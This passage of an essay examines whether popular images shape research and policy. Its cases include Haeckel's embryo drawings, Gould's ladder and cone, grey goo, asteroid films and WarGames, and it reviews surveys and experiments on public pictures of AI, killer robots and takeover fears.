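The later history offers better evidence that the pictures steered research. Interest in how development evolves revived around 1980, and embryologists then began to put Haeckel's grid in their own books. Hopwood argues that the grid gave structure to advanced reviews of the idea that vertebrate embryos start out different, converge on a common stage that looks like Haeckel's top row, and then diverge again. Whether such a stage exists was still an open question. *A Standard System to Study Vertebrate Embryos* (2009) denied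 that embryos have any highly conserved stage and attributed the idea to typological thinking, which looks for ideal types behind varied individuals. A year later, *Nature* published studies of gene activity that supported a conserved stage, with a cover that rebuilt Haeckel's grid from images of fruit-fly embryos.

The revival of interest came first, so the picture can't have caused it. The picture may have made biologists more likely to ask about a single shared stage, although von Baer had described the similarity of early embryos in 1828, forty years before Haeckel drew it. If the picture directed them to this question, the genetic studies suggest that it helped them.

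### The ladder and the cone

Gould thought pictures had done biology much more harm than this history suggests. He believed pictures persuade people more deeply than words, and that scientists had forgotten the difference between a picture and what it depicts. In his essay *Ladders and Cones*, he called the standard picture of an important idea a "canonical icon" and argued that two such icons had constrained thinking about evolution.

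The ladder is the row of figures that starts with a stooping ape and ends with an upright man. It makes evolution look like progress towards us, when the real history branches and several human species were sometimes alive at once. The cone is a tree of life that begins with a few simple forms at the bottom and widens steadily towards the top. Height on the page stands for time, but readers easily take it for improvement as well. The cone also cannot show a period long ago with more kinds of body than exist now.

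Gould's main evidence, which he had set out in *Wonderful Life* (1989), came from the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit of soft-bodied animals more than 500 million years old. Charles Walcott discovered it in 1909 and assigned nearly all the animals to familiar groups. From the 1970s Harry Whittington, Derek Briggs and Simon Conway Morris redescribed many of them and found some that seemed to belong to no known group. Gould concluded that Walcott had expected early life to be a simple version of later life, as in the cone, and had forced his fossils into familiar groups as a result. If Gould was right, the cone was part of the reason scientists missed a major discovery for about sixty years.

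Some of the palaeontologists Gould wrote about later disagreed with him. In 1992 Briggs, Richard Fortey and Matthew Wills compared the anatomy of early arthropods (the group that includes insects and crabs) with that of living ones and found the early ones no more varied. Conway Morris, one of the heroes of *Wonderful Life*, attacked the book in *The Crucible of Creation* (1998), arguing that many of the strange animals were early relatives of living groups. His own 1977 reconstruction of the most famous, *Hallucigenia*, showed it walking on stiff spines. Better fossils from China showed that he had drawn it upside down and that it was related to living velvet worms.

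These replies are about the animals and leave open whether the cone influenced Walcott, but they make that influence less necessary to explain his classification. If many of the fossils really were related to known groups, Walcott may have put them there as a sensible first guess, since any taxonomist tries known groups first. Gould himself pointed out that Walcott was running the Smithsonian Institution and had little time to study his fossils. Walcott also believed in steady progress, and someone with that belief would read the fossils the same way without ever having seen a cone. Whittington and his students, who had presumably seen the same trees in their own textbooks, overturned his classification after examining the specimens closely.

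### Pictures of prehistoric people

Artists have even less evidence to work from when they draw early humans, since nobody can see one. The archaeologist Stephanie Moser traced the history of these pictures in *Ancestral Images* (1998). The club, the animal skin and the cave are older than any scientific study of human origins, and artists took them from earlier pictures of mythical heroes, biblical ancestors and wild men of the woods. Moser argued that such pictures not only illustrate a theory but also make it convincing before anyone has argued for it.

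Two drawings in the *Illustrated London News* show how closely pictures could follow scientists' views. In 1909 the paper printed František Kupka's drawing of a Neanderthal whose skeleton had recently been found in France. It showed a hairy, stooping brute with a club, in line with the views of Marcellin Boule, the anatomist studying the bones. Two years later the paper printed a drawing by Amédée Forestier, who had taken advice from another anatomist, Arthur Keith. His Neanderthal sat by a fire and worked on a tool. The anatomists disagreed before the artists drew anything, so here the pictures came from the theories. The brutish version nevertheless became better known, and Boule's view prevailed for decades. Moser's evidence consists of selected pictures and their histories, so we can't tell from it how much of that success was due to the drawing and how much to Boule's authority.

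In a 1993 article, the archaeologist Diane Gifford-Gonzalez analysed 136 pictures of Ice Age humans from books for general readers. Men appeared in about 85% of them and women in only about half. The men hunted, made tools and painted caves. The women were often on their hands and knees scraping an animal hide, a figure so common that she named it the "Drudge-on-the-Hide". Bones and stone tools rarely show whether a man or a woman used them, so these scenes presented assumptions about who did the work as if they were archaeological findings.

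This is good evidence of what the pictures contain, but it doesn't show that they stopped archaeologists from studying women's work. Showing that would require a similar count of research papers and some way to separate the pictures' influence from that of their sources. In the 1960s many anthropologists held that hunting by men had driven human evolution. An artist advised by one of them would have painted a hunt, and that anthropologist's student would have studied hunting even without seeing the painting. Archaeologists started to study gender seriously in the 1980s, as feminist scholars criticised the theory and the pictures together.

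### Six conditions for entrenchment

These cases suggest six conditions that help a picture to stay in use after experts have criticised it:

1. **It fills a visual gap.** Most of Haeckel's readers had never seen a mammalian embryo, and nobody has seen a living Neanderthal.
2. **It is easy to copy.** Publishers could reproduce Romanes's version of the grid cheaply and with permission. Anyone can draw the ladder as a row of silhouettes and put a joke at the end.
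3. **It is useful to experts and the public alike.** A Cambridge lecturer recommended Haeckel's plate, while editors and journalists, according to *The cult of amphioxus in German Darwinism*, helped to take his book into middle-class homes.
4. **An attack on it looks like an attack on a cause.** German professors who disliked Haeckel's drawings condemned Brass because he also opposed evolution.
5. **Its home is away from the people who could correct it.** For most of the twentieth century the grid appeared in general biology textbooks, which embryologists had little reason to read closely.
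6. **People forget past criticism.** Richardson accused Haeckel in 1997 of something Rütimeyer had noticed in 1868.

The third and fifth conditions are compatible because "experts" refers to different people in each. General biologists found the grid useful for teaching evolution, but it took a specialist in vertebrate embryos to see what was wrong with it. Fleck's two circles are too simple here, because a botany professor who writes a textbook is an expert to the students but a layman about embryos.

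The list is based mainly on one thoroughly studied picture and on cases that historians chose because the pictures had lasted. A proper test would also look at pictures that met most of the conditions but disappeared. The closest thing to a comparison in this history is Hesse's grid, which filled the same gap and served the same cause with fewer errors, yet textbook authors preferred to copy Haeckel's. Whether the humanoid robot and the sudden takeover meet the conditions is a separate question, and a picture could meet all six without affecting any researcher's choice of problem.

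The fifth condition even makes a picture less likely to steer research. Specialists who never use a picture have no reason to correct it, but it also has little chance to mislead them. Haeckel's grid was safest from correction in the decades when embryologists ignored it. Once they used it in their own reviews, it could influence their questions, and within about fifteen years one of them compared it with real embryos and found the errors.

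## Popular images and research funding: grey goo, asteroids and WarGames

A popular image is more likely to change research when it reaches the people who decide on budgets. Textbook publishers kept printing Haeckel's embryo drawings for a century, but they didn't fund embryology. People have claimed that popular images did reach funders and change research in nanotechnology, the search for dangerous asteroids and computer security.

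### Grey goo and the chemists

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed machines called assemblers, which would build things by putting molecules in place one at a time. Assemblers could also copy themselves, so people could have billions of them cheaply. Drexler warned that a badly designed assembler might never stop copying itself, a danger that became known as grey goo.

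The wider public heard about grey goo much later. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that some technologies, including nanotechnology, were so dangerous that scientists should give them up. In Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* (2002), swarms of tiny machines escape from a laboratory and hunt people. Early in 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, called for a moratorium on nanotechnology. That April newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, though he later said he had never used the expression.

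Public funding for nanotechnology grew throughout the alarm about grey goo. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and on 3 December 2003 President Bush signed an act that authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. The money was mostly for materials, electronics and chemistry at very small scales, with hardly anything for the assemblers Drexler had proposed. In a 2004 article, *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding*, Drexler argued that researchers from many fields had adopted the word "nanotechnology" because it attracted money. He said they then feared that public alarm about assemblers would endanger that money, so they tried to define nanotechnology in a way that excluded them.

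The text of the act partly supports him. The House of Representatives had wanted a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's term for production by assemblers, was feasible. The final act instead asked about "molecular self-assembly", which usually means molecules arranging themselves, a process chemists already knew was possible. But the act also ordered a study of responsible development covering self-replicating machines and their release into the environment. Legislators probably would not have included these topics if they had wanted everyone to forget about grey goo.

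The rival explanation is that chemists thought assemblers wouldn't work. Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction, and that there wasn't enough room for them. He also argued that the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, some of which would stick to whatever they were moving. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes bring molecules together in the right position without gripping every atom, and he thought machines could do something similar. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, where many of the materials Drexler had in mind can't be made. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed their exchange two days before Bush signed the act.

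The two explanations are hard to separate because Smalley was worried about the image as well as the chemistry. He had read school pupils' essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half of the pupils assumed that self-replicating machines were possible, and most of those were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. His concern about the image may explain why he argued so publicly, but it doesn't make his chemistry wrong.

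Scientists also doubted Drexler's ideas before the public became alarmed about grey goo. *Scientific American* had published a long sceptical article about his ideas in 1996, and no American agency had built a large programme around assemblers before Joy's essay. In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such manufacturing would perform. A cautious funder could therefore have turned Drexler down without considering grey goo. The alarm probably lost him some allies, and perhaps the feasibility study, but he would have struggled to get large grants anyway.

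In Britain, alarm about grey goo helped draw attention to a more likely danger, that nanoparticles might be toxic if people inhaled them. In June 2003 the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology. They reported in July 2004 that they had seen no evidence that self-replicating machines were possible in the foreseeable future, and they discussed such machines in an annex. They were more concerned about nanoparticles, which companies were already making. They recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, and they proposed a research centre on toxicity, which the government declined to set up. Toxicologists and the ETC Group had already raised the problem, but public worry about grey goo gave the academies an occasion to recommend work on it.

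### Asteroids: the comet or the films?

Astronomers who worried about asteroids were much friendlier to fiction. In 1990 Congress asked for a plan to search for asteroids that might hit Earth, and a NASA committee published one in 1992. The committee called the search the Spaceguard Survey, after Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973), in which governments set up Spaceguard after an asteroid devastates northern Italy. It proposed six new telescopes, which would take 25 years to find most of the large asteroids that might hit Earth, but Congress did not fund them.

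In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some about as large as Earth. The same week, the science committee of the House of Representatives voted to make NASA plan a ten-year search. Two films about objects on a collision course with Earth came out in 1998, *Deep Impact* on 8 May and *Armageddon* on 1 July. On 21 May, between the two releases, a House subcommittee held a hearing on asteroids. According to NASA's *U.S. Congressional Hearings and Statements* (2008), the hearing covered the goal of cataloguing 90% of near-Earth objects more than a kilometre across within a decade. The subcommittee asked for an action plan, which it received on 9 June.

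NASA adopted the goal that year. Congress first wrote a search target into law in 2005, although people sometimes call NASA's earlier goal a mandate from Congress. The 2005 act extended the search to objects at least 140 metres across, according to the B612 Foundation, which campaigns for protection against asteroids.

The House held a hearing on asteroids in 1993, and its science committee voted for a search in 1994, before either film came out. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work as film consultants, credits the films with bringing about public hearings. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies*, he says that the advisers on both films wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" that kept people from taking asteroids seriously, and that the films succeeded.

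Dana Rohrabacher, the chairman of the 1998 hearing, opened it by praising his colleague George Brown's long record of pressing the executive branch to catalogue asteroids, according to *Asteroids* (1998), a memo on the hearing. Rohrabacher had himself been concerned about asteroids more or less throughout his time in Congress, according to the news site SpaceRef. The films may have helped him attract an audience, but they were not the source of his interest.

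Two other events make it harder to isolate the films' effect. In March 1998 astronomers announced that the asteroid 1997 XF11 might hit Earth in 2028, then withdrew the warning a day later. That month, an automated telescope project run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with Air Force support began regular searches. It soon found asteroids much faster than earlier projects, which made NASA's target realistic without the six telescopes in the 1992 plan.

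The comet probably mattered more than the films. The committee voted while fragments were still hitting Jupiter, and people could no longer say that such collisions belonged to the age of the dinosaurs. But the comet didn't start the campaign for a search, and NASA took four more years to adopt the search target.

Later decisions and appeals also suggest that real collisions are more persuasive than films. *An Open Letter to Congress on Near Earth Objects* (2003) cited the comet and the Russian impacts of 1908 and 1947. Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg point out in *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* that NASA took on formal responsibility for planetary defence in 2016, after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013. By contrast, Anthony Weiner, a congressman from New York, argued in a speech reported by TerraDaily that if the country could spend $100 million on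 a summer film, it could afford to give NASA the means to protect the country. Ed Weiler, NASA's head of space science, thought it was too early to extend the search to all the smaller asteroids.

The astronomers argued that a small chance of an enormous disaster justified the modest expense of a search, and their case didn't depend on a frightening scene. In *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998), Chapman estimated that an object more than a kilometre across hits Earth about once in 100,000 years, a chance of one in a thousand per century. He told the subcommittee at the May hearing that people could still sleep well at night (*The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, 1998).

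Fiction may have had more influence on what astronomers wanted to do about an asteroid after finding it. Mellor (2007) argued in *Colliding Worlds* that astronomers had framed asteroids as science fiction did, as a threat from which technology would save humanity. Such a story has to end with somebody destroying or deflecting the asteroid. In Mellor's view, this drew the astronomers into working with scientists from the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme for shooting down missiles from space, despite misgivings about weapons in space. The cooperation is easy to confirm. For example, one of the five witnesses at the 1998 hearing was Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory.

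If Mellor is right, stories changed which defences against asteroids scientists considered, as well as how much attention the subject received. But engineers could have proposed nuclear weapons without the influence of fiction, because the weapons laboratories were looking for new work at the end of the Cold War and a nuclear explosion is one of the few things that might deflect a large asteroid at short notice.

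The National Space Society, a space advocacy group, repeats the novelist Larry Niven's recollection that the physicist Luis Alvarez had declared, "The dinosaurs were killed by Lucifer's Hammer!" *Lucifer's Hammer* (1977) is Niven and Jerry Pournelle's novel about a comet impact. At most, the remark suggests that Alvarez knew the book. He and his colleagues based their theory that an impact killed the dinosaurs on a thin layer of clay with far more iridium, a metal common in meteorites, than rocks on Earth usually contain.

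### WarGames and the president's question

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager uses his home computer to dial telephone numbers in search of other computers. He breaks into one at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and nearly starts a nuclear war, thinking he is playing a game. In *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, Kaplan (2016) used interviews and documents from the Reagan Library to trace what happened after President Reagan saw the film.

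Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting about arms talks, he described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. Vessey returned a week later and told him, "the problem is much worse than you think". Officials spent the next 15 months on memos and studies, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a national security directive on protecting telecommunications and computers.

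The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), also gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) authority to conduct or approve research on protecting such systems. It required the director to review government departments' security budgets every year.

The warning in *WarGames* had come from an expert. While writing the script, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes wondered whether the military would leave a computer connected to the public telephone network. They asked Willis Ware, the head of computer science at the RAND Corporation think tank, who had helped to design NORAD's software. He told them that some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a connection open, so anybody who dialled the right number could get in. Ware had warned about such weaknesses in a 1967 paper.

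The film reached the president through a family friendship. The Reagans had often come to dinner at Lasker's parents' house when he was a child, and Lasker told MEL Magazine that he arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan's office. Vessey passed the president's question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the NSA and was an old friend of Ware's. Latham knew the answer because the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications systems, and he became the main author of the directive. It is unusual to be able to trace a popular image's influence on a decision this completely, from the film to the directive, with a named person at each step.

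However, the government had been working on the problem for years. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1999), a formerly secret history written for the NSA, describes a slow and reluctant response to Ware's warnings. In 1972, during a security test of a new system at the Defense Intelligence Agency, an attacker at a distant terminal took control of the system. The NSA's director later asked for 67 posts for computer security and got none. But on 1 January 1981, more than two years before the film, the Defense Department set up a Computer Security Center. Kaplan's statement that Ware's warnings "went unheeded for decades" is therefore exaggerated.

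Earlier presidents had also dealt with related threats. The Federation of American Scientists' *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (2012) describes a Ford administration directive on Soviet interception of private American communications. NSDD-145 continued programmes begun under Carter. In *Notes on the Evolution of Computer Security Policy in the US Government*, Warner (2015) traces the policy to 1965 and says the American government and military were among the first to warn of the dangers.

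Johnson explains NSDD-145 without mentioning *WarGames*. He attributes it to Soviet interception, poor security at the Moscow embassy, concern about computer break-ins and pressure from a group of National Security Council staff who wanted the NSA in charge. He also lists the exposure of John Walker's spy ring, but Walker's arrest came in May 1985, eight months after Reagan signed the directive. As an official NSA historian, Johnson may have looked mainly for causes inside the government. Still, most of his reasons would have existed if Reagan had not seen the film.

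The directive's contents also fit Johnson's explanation better. It is mostly about hostile intelligence services, though it mentions terrorists and criminals, and a curious teenager would hardly have been its main target. *WarGames* also showed a second danger, which its makers thought central. In the film, the military has given a computer control of the missiles, and the computer tries to play the war to the end. Lasker recalled that a NORAD general liked the message about keeping humans involved in decisions about nuclear weapons. NSDD-145 does not address that danger. The president's question prompted officials to act, but they answered it with the threats and remedies they already knew.

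The film probably sped up the directive or gave Latham more authority to write it. Without *WarGames*, the NSC staff would still have been pressing for a new policy, but we can't tell whether they would have succeeded by 1984. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, says that Reagan watched films for entertainment and had formed his opinions on nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union much earlier. But Reagan could have held firm views about missiles without ever having thought about somebody dialling into a computer.

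The influence of WarGames on Congress may be clearer. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees considering the first federal laws against hacking watched clips from the film and heard that it depicted the threat realistically. Many members disliked NSDD-145 because they distrusted the military's involvement in civilian computers. In 1987 Congress passed a law that left the NSA responsible for national security systems and gave most of the others to a civilian agency.

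### Why the effects differed

In all three cases, experts had raised the danger before the best-known films or public alarm, but they stood to gain or lose different things from the publicity. Nanotechnology researchers already had a large programme that a frightened public might have taken away, so they had good reason to keep Drexler at a distance, whatever they thought of his chemistry. The astronomers had little money to lose, so even a silly film could help by making a congressman willing to discuss asteroids. Ware had contacts throughout the defence establishment but needed the president's attention, which *WarGames* attracted.

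An image can therefore repel funders, support a case that experts have already made, or help bring their warning to an official's attention. It may have more than one of these effects on the same field. The Terminator, for example, could put off academics and still help safety researchers get a minister's attention.

It also matters whether anyone can say how realistic the image is. In *The Wrath of Khong*, Slaughter found that science fiction from the pulp magazine era helped American policymakers to define a situation and consider what to do, but not to judge the stakes or a policy's chances of success. Reagan's officials could make that judgement within a week because the NSA had experience of breaking into computers, and Chapman could give Congress odds for an asteroid impact. The argument about assemblers was harder to settle because no one had built one. Policymakers had to decide whether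 to trust Drexler or Smalley, and the image could more easily affect that decision.

*Meteor* (1979) is a useful comparison because it had no obvious effect on policy. In the film, which has a plot fairly similar to that of *Armageddon*, the United States and the Soviet Union fire nuclear missiles at an asteroid heading for Earth. Congress did not ask NASA to plan a search for asteroids until 1990. By then Alvarez's theory had made impacts a serious scientific subject, and in 1989 an asteroid several hundred metres across had passed Earth at less than twice the distance of the Moon.

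## Whether images influence researchers, the public and officials

An image can change a research agenda only by changing what people do, so the best evidence would come from those who choose research problems or decide who gets funding. Most studies of how pictures and stories of AI affect people have instead surveyed the general public, probably because ordinary adults are much easier to recruit than the heads of foundations.

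### What AI researchers read

Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard came closest to asking the right people. For their pilot study, *What AI researchers read*, they interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading and combined the answers with previously published evidence. They concluded that literature plays a role in research focus, career choice, the formation of communities, science communication, ethical thinking, and ideas about future societies.

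The examples of fiction influencing research focus are modest. *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) describes a researcher in network technology whose team read William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* when it came out. The book made them want a cooler interface but didn't give them their research ideas. Another interviewee worked on affective computing, which deals with human emotion, and said that Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of how people behave. On career choice, one researcher cited Isaac Asimov's robot stories as a key reason for wanting to become an expert in cognitive robotics. The robot image seems to have attracted that person to building robots rather than to studying how they might go wrong.

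Dillon gives examples but doesn't count how many of the twenty changed what they worked on because of fiction. She says that claims of direct influence are very rare and often turn out to be apocryphal. For instance, people like to credit Arthur C. Clarke with inventing the communications satellite in a story, but he proposed it in a letter to *Wireless World* in 1945. In her clearest example of fiction steering research, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, spent six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory trying unsuccessfully to design a pulley for the space elevator in one of Clarke's novels. Without the novel, he would presumably have spent those months on something else, but the project had nothing to do with AI.

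Interviews like these also depend on memory. A scientist who loved Asimov at twelve may credit him with an interest that came from a good mathematics teacher, and nobody interviewed the people who loved Asimov but chose other careers. *Science Fiction in the Lives of Scientists and Engineers*, by Fleischmann and Templeton, looks at childhood reading and later research paths, where the same difficulty arises. Measuring the effect would require following young people who do and don't read science fiction for years to see which of them enter the field.

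Fiction may also affect who feels they belong in a laboratory. A major British AI centre named two communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and one researcher took this as a sign that she ought to read their books. Dillon suspects that such shared reading helps some people enter the field and keeps others out. This could alter the research agenda even if no one's views changed, because different people might choose different problems.

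Researchers do encounter popular images of AI when they explain their work. Several of Dillon's interviewees said they had to know stories such as *The Terminator*, if only to explain why the science was nothing like them. In *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, nine of ten British interviewees and four of eight Canadians talked about exaggerated portrayals of AI, and one complained of reporting that treats it as though "it's from the films". Gallagher, Avgoustopoulos and colleagues (2025) interviewed 108 machine-learning researchers for *The challenges and writing practices of communicating artificial intelligence and machine learning*, but they too mainly studied how researchers communicate amid the hype. A researcher can correct a journalist's picture of AI without changing their own research.

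### Herbert Simon's library

The most detailed evidence about a single researcher concerns Herbert Simon, another founder of AI. For *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) assembled an archive of about 37,000 documents from Simon's papers and compared his writing with about 450 books from his library. Wiscomb reads Simon's first book, *Administrative Behavior*, in light of the Greek and Roman tragedies that Simon loved and translated, and argues that Simon carried its account of the decision-maker over into the Logic Theorist, an early program that proved mathematical theorems. Simon also sought out the writer Jorge Luis Borges to talk about free will.

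Wiscomb concludes that literature profoundly shaped Simon's scientific work. An archive can show what Simon read and when, but it is much harder to show that the Logic Theorist would have been a different program if he had read only economics. Even if Wiscomb is right, the influence came from tragedy and Borges, so it would not show that fictional robots influence researchers.

A similar study of I. J. Good's papers would be more relevant to AI safety. It might show whether the science-fiction story he mentioned prompted his argument or whether he remembered it afterwards as a convenient illustration.

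### Safety researchers

No study appears to have asked AI safety researchers in particular whether popular images affected their choice of problem. This is surprising, because critics have accused them of this for years and the field is small enough to survey.

Anecdotes suggest that fiction brought some people into the community around AI safety, though not necessarily fiction about AI. At a 2014 reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, some participants looked for questions that would divide the group in two. One of them recalled that the first question to split it in half was whether people had come because of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky about a boy who applies scientific thinking to magic. The novel may have introduced readers to Yudkowsky and so to his arguments about AI, but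 it did so without popular images of AI such as a metal skeleton or a machine uprising.

In his survey of AI experts, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four readings before asking follow-up questions: an excerpt from Stuart Russell summarising the fears about alignment, Bill Joy's essay on dangerous technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that mentions neither AGI nor existential risk. This is a better design than asking people to remember their childhood, but with 111 participants, fewer than 30 were available for each reading, so the experiment could detect only a large difference. The readings also make different arguments. If Aschenbrenner's scenario moved people more than Russell's summary, the cause might be its vividness or its reasoning. To test the effect of the image alone, Field would have needed to present the same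 argument with and without the scene.

### What the public pictures

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain for *Scary Robots* and asked those who had heard of AI to describe it as they would to a friend. Of the 622 who did, about 42% gave a plausible account of computers doing things such as learning or making decisions, while 25% mentioned robots. In a Polish survey cited in *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen*, people asked for an example of AI most often named a humanoid robot, an advanced computer or a self-driving car. The humanoid robot image is clearly common, but most of the people in Britain who described AI did not mention robots.

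Cave and colleagues then showed respondents eight short accounts of what AI might do, four hopeful and four worrying. One, called "Uprising", said that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us. About 44% of respondents had heard this idea in the media or in conversation, 45% were concerned about it and 30% thought it likely to come true. More people, 55%, had heard that AI might make us over-reliant on machines and replace humans in jobs and relationships, and this also caused more concern. Computers could become more powerful than us without rebelling, so the "Uprising" figures may overstate how many people expected a takeover.

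Many people recognise the takeover image when shown it but seldom bring it up themselves. Only 14 of the 622 descriptions mentioned fiction, and just two of those named *The Terminator*. In another survey, more than 90% of people named neither AI nor robots when listing the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century. They typically mentioned climate change, an asteroid or a pandemic. This suggests that people can know the takeover story without expecting it to happen. The researchers reported the survey result in an online discussion without a sample size, so the exact percentage doesn't mean much.

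### Do films change what people believe?

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, tried to connect beliefs about AI with films, television and games. They showed clips from *Terminator 2* and other films to focus groups of students and staff at the University of Texas, and used the discussions to write a survey. In spring 2020, 1,222 people in the United States answered it. When asked for one word to describe AI, 36.7% thought of robots or androids. From a list of images, 527 people chose killer robots, although more chose helpful ones. But only 228 said AI could take over the world, while 624 said it could replace human jobs.

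In a survey by Nader and colleagues, people who got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. Whether people found entertainment media's depictions of AI realistic seemed to matter more. About 24% of those who found them realistic said AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who disagreed. Nader and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.005), but a standard test on the counts they print for these two groups gives a p-value of about 0.2, so the difference could easily be chance. Their test may also have included respondents who had no opinion about realism. The gap is small in any case, and the fear may come first, since people who already fear a takeover are likely to find films such as *The Terminator* more realistic.

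People who found the films realistic were also considerably more optimistic about AI's future, which suggests that films do not simply frighten people. Some, such as *Star Wars* and *Wall-E*, have robots that most audiences like.

Later surveys also had mixed results. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed the same Americans more than once during 2020, so they could look at changes in opinion. Following technology news predicted a change in support for AI, but watching science fiction did so only in combination with people's other media use and conversations. In a survey of 1,035 Americans about programs that generate pictures, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2025), in *Artists or art thieves?*, found that viewers of science fiction were more likely both to support AI art and to expect the programs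 to take jobs. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of research published up to 2025, concludes that the effect of science fiction depends heavily on context.

None of these surveys can separate the effect of watching science fiction from the reasons people choose to watch it. Most of the data also predate ChatGPT. Someone asked to picture AI in 2020 might have known little about it except from films, but many people now use a chatbot every day.

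### "Killer robots" as a label

Experiments avoid the problem of people choosing what they see by assigning it at random. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested whether science fiction explains opposition to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and the campaigners' opponents accuse them of using films to scare the public.

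Young and Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots, and described the results in Good Authority, a political science publication. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so the researchers could test whether thinking about the films changed those opinions. They also varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots". Neither the order nor the wording had a significant effect on opinions in the sample as a whole.

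People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and their opposition was stronger when the film questions came first. The effect of question order is more informative because the order was random, whereas heavy viewers might have opposed the weapons for some other reason, such as their politics. The reminder seems to have strengthened fans' opposition without affecting anyone else's views.

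Young and Carpenter reasonably played down this effect because devoted fans are a small part of the general public. But it matters more for AI safety than their conclusion might suggest. If AI researchers read and watch as much science fiction as Dillon's interviewees suggest, they may resemble the fans more than the average voter. Nobody has repeated the experiment with researchers, who might resist the reminder because they know far more about the subject.

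Carpenter had found in an earlier survey that support for a campaign against autonomous weapons didn't depend on whether its name included "killer robots". She thought the label affected media coverage but that the public's fear came from the weapons themselves. But Michael Horowitz reported in a reply on Duck of Minerva, *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), that support for the weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary. People seem to respond more to a reason for having the weapons than to a frightening name for them.

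### Changing the picture itself

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues varied pictures of AI and statements about it independently. In March 2020, they gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI and randomly assigned each of them to one of four texts and one of four image conditions. The texts said that AI could improve lives and solve problems, that it could "spell the end of humanity", both, or neither. Participants saw pictures of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, two friendly personal robots, or the villains of *The Terminator* and *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, or they saw no pictures.

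Participants then said whether they supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research and banning AI altogether. Bingaman and colleagues averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 4, where 4 meant the most support for AI.

The images had no significant effect by themselves, although each group contained more than 450 people. The text had a small effect, with support averaging 2.59 among people who read only about the benefits and 2.41 among those who read only about the dangers. The images mattered in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the voice assistants and read about the benefits, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw Skynet and Ultron and read about the end of humanity.

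Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people didn't know what to conclude from the pictures alone, and that a matching text made the message clear. If so, replacing newspapers' Terminator pictures may achieve less than critics hope when the articles stay the same. But participants saw the pictures once, in a survey, and most had presumably seen killer robots many times before. The experiment measured the effect of one more exposure, so it doesn't show what people would think if they had never seen such images.

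It is also the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring an effect on research funding. But the score combines three questions, so it doesn't show whether the images changed support for public funding in particular. The funding question was also about AI research in general, and a person frightened by Skynet might oppose that funding but still want the government to spend more on safety.

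Using real technology may also affect support for funding. According to the University of Delaware, 46% of Americans who used a voice assistant supported public funding of AI research, compared with 37% of those who didn't. Using an assistant may have reassured people, or those who already liked AI may have been more willing to buy one.

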